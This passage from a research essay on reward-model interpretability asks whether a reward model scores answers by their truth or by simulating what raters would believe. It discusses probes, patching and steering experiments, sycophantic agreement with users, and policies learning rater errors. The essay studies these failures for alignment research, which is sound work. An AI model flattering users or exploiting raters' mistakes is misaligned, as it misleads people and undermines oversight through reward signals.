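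Giving the rater a false belief would be more informative than varying the rater's expertise. Expertise moves the rater's expected verdict towards the truth, and mentioning an expert might make any reward model favour technical language. Suppose instead the prompt states that the rater relies on a quiz book that wrongly names Canberra as the Olympic host. This would raise Canberra's score if the reward model simulates the rater, but should not if it estimates quality.

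If adding a description of the rater to the prompt doesn't change the score, the model could still be simulating a rater. Reward models usually train without any such description, so a network might simulate a typical rater and ignore descriptions of anyone else. If the score does change, the description may have prompted a simulation that the model doesn't normally run. To check, researchers could test whether the description acts through the same rater direction that affects the score when the prompt doesn't mention a rater.

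### Information that is present but unused

Information that a probe finds in a network may have no effect on the network's output. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026), probes extracted the right answer to logic problems from a Qwen model with 97% accuracy, while the model's own scoring of the three possible answers was 33% accurate, no better than guessing.

But the model did use some of the information. On a harder set of problems, it chose "unknown" for 999 out of 1,000. When Yan and colleagues added one constant to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false", accuracy rose to 60%. The scores therefore already contained some information about the right answer, but a bias towards "unknown" hid it. Similarly, a reward model could always rank Sydney first but do so by a wider margin if Sydney were correct. Researchers should therefore measure how far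 the score moves as well as which answer ranks first.

The swaps are meant to show whether the information affects the score, but they can also mislead. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) found a direction in a language model that controlled sycophancy when researchers changed it, but captured only part of what happens when a model is sycophantic without intervention. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement and factual agreement were easy to tell apart in a network's activations, but steering with a direction computed from both together didn't seem to affect one more than the other.

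The best reply is to remove a direction during an ordinary run and see what the network can no longer do. Steele and colleagues did this with the part of a model that selects what a character believes instead of what is actually true. In one model, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. If removing the "is correct" direction from a reward model barely changed its scores on ordinary answers, those scores would not depend much on correctness.

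*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a failed intervention that is less worrying for reward models. Probes could tell working programs from broken ones, even when the two differed by an edit as small as changing "<" to "<=". But pushing the model towards the "working" direction as it wrote code lowered the share of programs that passed their tests from 43% to 39%. A model that writes code has to find the particular repair, which a general signal that something is wrong doesn't supply, while a reward model only has to lower the score.

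### Simulators that contain the truth

Finding the truth inside a reward model doesn't rule out rater simulation, because a good simulator may need the truth to make its predictions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports the Alice and Bob experiment described earlier. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and a model more or less has to work out the correct sum to apply that rule. Across the 12 datasets, the best probing method recovered 89% of the difference between contexts where the model answered truthfully and those where it didn't. It recovered 75% when the probe was trained only on easy questions about Alice and tested on hard ones about Bob.

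A rater simulation may also need to represent the truth, because some raters know it. In the invented example, 31% of them choose Canberra. Changing the "is correct" direction early in the network could therefore change the predicted verdict, which would change the score. To rule this out, the test holds the rater direction fixed while changing the "is correct" direction. If the score then stays the same, this reward model uses the truth only to predict what raters will think.

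We also can't settle the question by checking whether a reward model works out what is true before it works out what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a network could work out the belief first. A thief rigs a camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the viewer is certain to think the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it.

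### Looking for the wrong thing or in the wrong place

A direction that seems to represent truth may instead represent something that usually accompanies it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that probes might detect which beliefs are commonly held. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested methods that look for knowledge without labels. They told a model that Alice was an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied, then added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The methods found Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues expect that separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates will remain difficult.

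Using labelled answers of all four kinds removes much of this problem, since the data then include both popular errors and unpopular truths. But a direction that seems to represent "a rater would think it correct" might instead represent "people often write this". The quiz book helps distinguish the two, because it changes what the rater believes without changing how often people write that Sydney hosted the Olympics.

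Researchers could also find the right information but change it at the wrong point in the network. Steele and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." When they altered the models' record of the colour at the colour words, answers about Anna's belief and about the real cup changed almost equally. A probe at the same position perfectly distinguished colour words describing the belief from those describing reality, but the part that controlled the colour didn't use that information. The models separated the two only later, at the end of the question, so anyone who tested only the colour words would have wrongly concluded that they never did. Researchers therefore need to repeat the swaps in a reward model at many layers and positions, including the last position, where the scalar head takes its input.

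### Patches that disturb the rest of the network

The effect of patching one part of a network depends on what the rest is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Restoring one part's normal activity in a run on an altered sentence raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.575. Disrupting the same part in a run on the original sentence lowered that preference by only 0.294. The difference, −2.281, is an *interaction* between that part and the rest of the network.

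Interactions can change which parts seem important. On the same task in a larger version of GPT-2, the rankings from the two kinds of patching had a correlation of only 0.15. But on a task where the two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that interactions shrink as the two internal states get closer. So two answers that differ only in saying "Sydney" or "Canberra" make a much better pair than a graceful paragraph and a terse note. Researchers should still patch in both directions and report any disagreement.

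A patch may also push a network into a state that no real text would produce, and the score might then move because the network is malfunctioning. Nadaf's software library checks for this by comparing each patched state with the states that ordinary preference data produce. It treats an unusual state as harmless if the score hardly moves and as suspect if the score moves a lot. Swapping values between two real answers should produce suspect states less often than adding an arbitrary amount of "correctness".

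### Who knows the right answers?

The test needs two sets of labels. One records what the raters think, and should come from the people who supplied the training data or from others like them. The other records what is true, so it can only cover questions whose answers someone knows. These labels are easy to get for capital cities and possible to get for medical questions that specialists have since settled. Researchers can also plant an error themselves, so they know it is there.

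None of this works for outputs that nobody can judge. Researchers would have to find the directions on questions people can check and assume those directions mean the same thing on harder ones. The drop from 89% to 75% in the experiment with Alice and Bob suggests the assumption holds fairly well over a modest increase in difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence about answers that no expert understands.

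The result may also depend on the kind of truth being tested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on the others. They failed on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed, for example, to have a PhD in mathematics. On those cases they scored about 0.55 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained on all the data worked on every kind of case, so there was a shared direction.

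But steering along that direction, shared across subjects, made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most of the subject-specific directions made it slightly better. A reward model might likewise score by correctness in mathematics and by predicted approval in medicine. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each subject, because an average could be inaccurate for both.

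### When there may be no answer

For some reward models, there may be no fact about which property the score tracks. If raters were right about nearly everything in the training data, the network may have learned a single direction for answers that seem right. The directions for "is correct" and "a rater would think it correct" would then be almost the same, and changing one would also change the other. The model would still score the answers about Australia's capital, but the result might depend on chance details of training.

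Steele and colleagues mention four criteria that philosophers have proposed for deciding whether an internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They take no position on whether their own models meet these criteria, but we could apply them to a direction that supposedly represents the raters' verdict. The direction should predict real verdicts, its predictions should be consistent with one another, it should work the same way across subjects, and the reward model's score should depend on it. If the direction met only two or three of these criteria, calling the model a rater simulation would be partly a choice of words.

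### What a developer could do with the result

If only the rater direction affects the score, the developer should expect a policy to learn the mistakes that raters tend to miss. Better training methods won't help much if the judgments stay the same, but better-informed raters should. If the reward model also responds to descriptions of the rater, the developer could state in the input that the rater is an expert. This would take little work, but the scores could be no better than the model's prediction of what an expert would say.

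If only the "is correct" direction moves the score, the reward model could be right where its raters are wrong, and the developer's main task would be to find the distorted weights. In the invented example, the distorted weight is the 1.6 points given for a famous city. Training on pairs in which the less famous city is correct should reduce that weight, while training on more judgments from the same raters could increase it.

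If neither direction moves the score, the developer can't yet conclude that the reward model relies on surface correlates, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong part of the model. Editing the answers would help settle this. If adding a confident phrase reliably raises the score and correcting a false claim doesn't, the developer shouldn't use the model to train a policy on tasks where facts matter.

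If both directions move the score, the developer can compare their effects in each subject and rely on the reward model only where correctness has the larger effect. All of these conclusions apply only to outputs like the ones tested. A policy drifts towards unfamiliar outputs as it trains, so the developer would have to repeat the swaps on its current outputs and find out each time which of them are correct.
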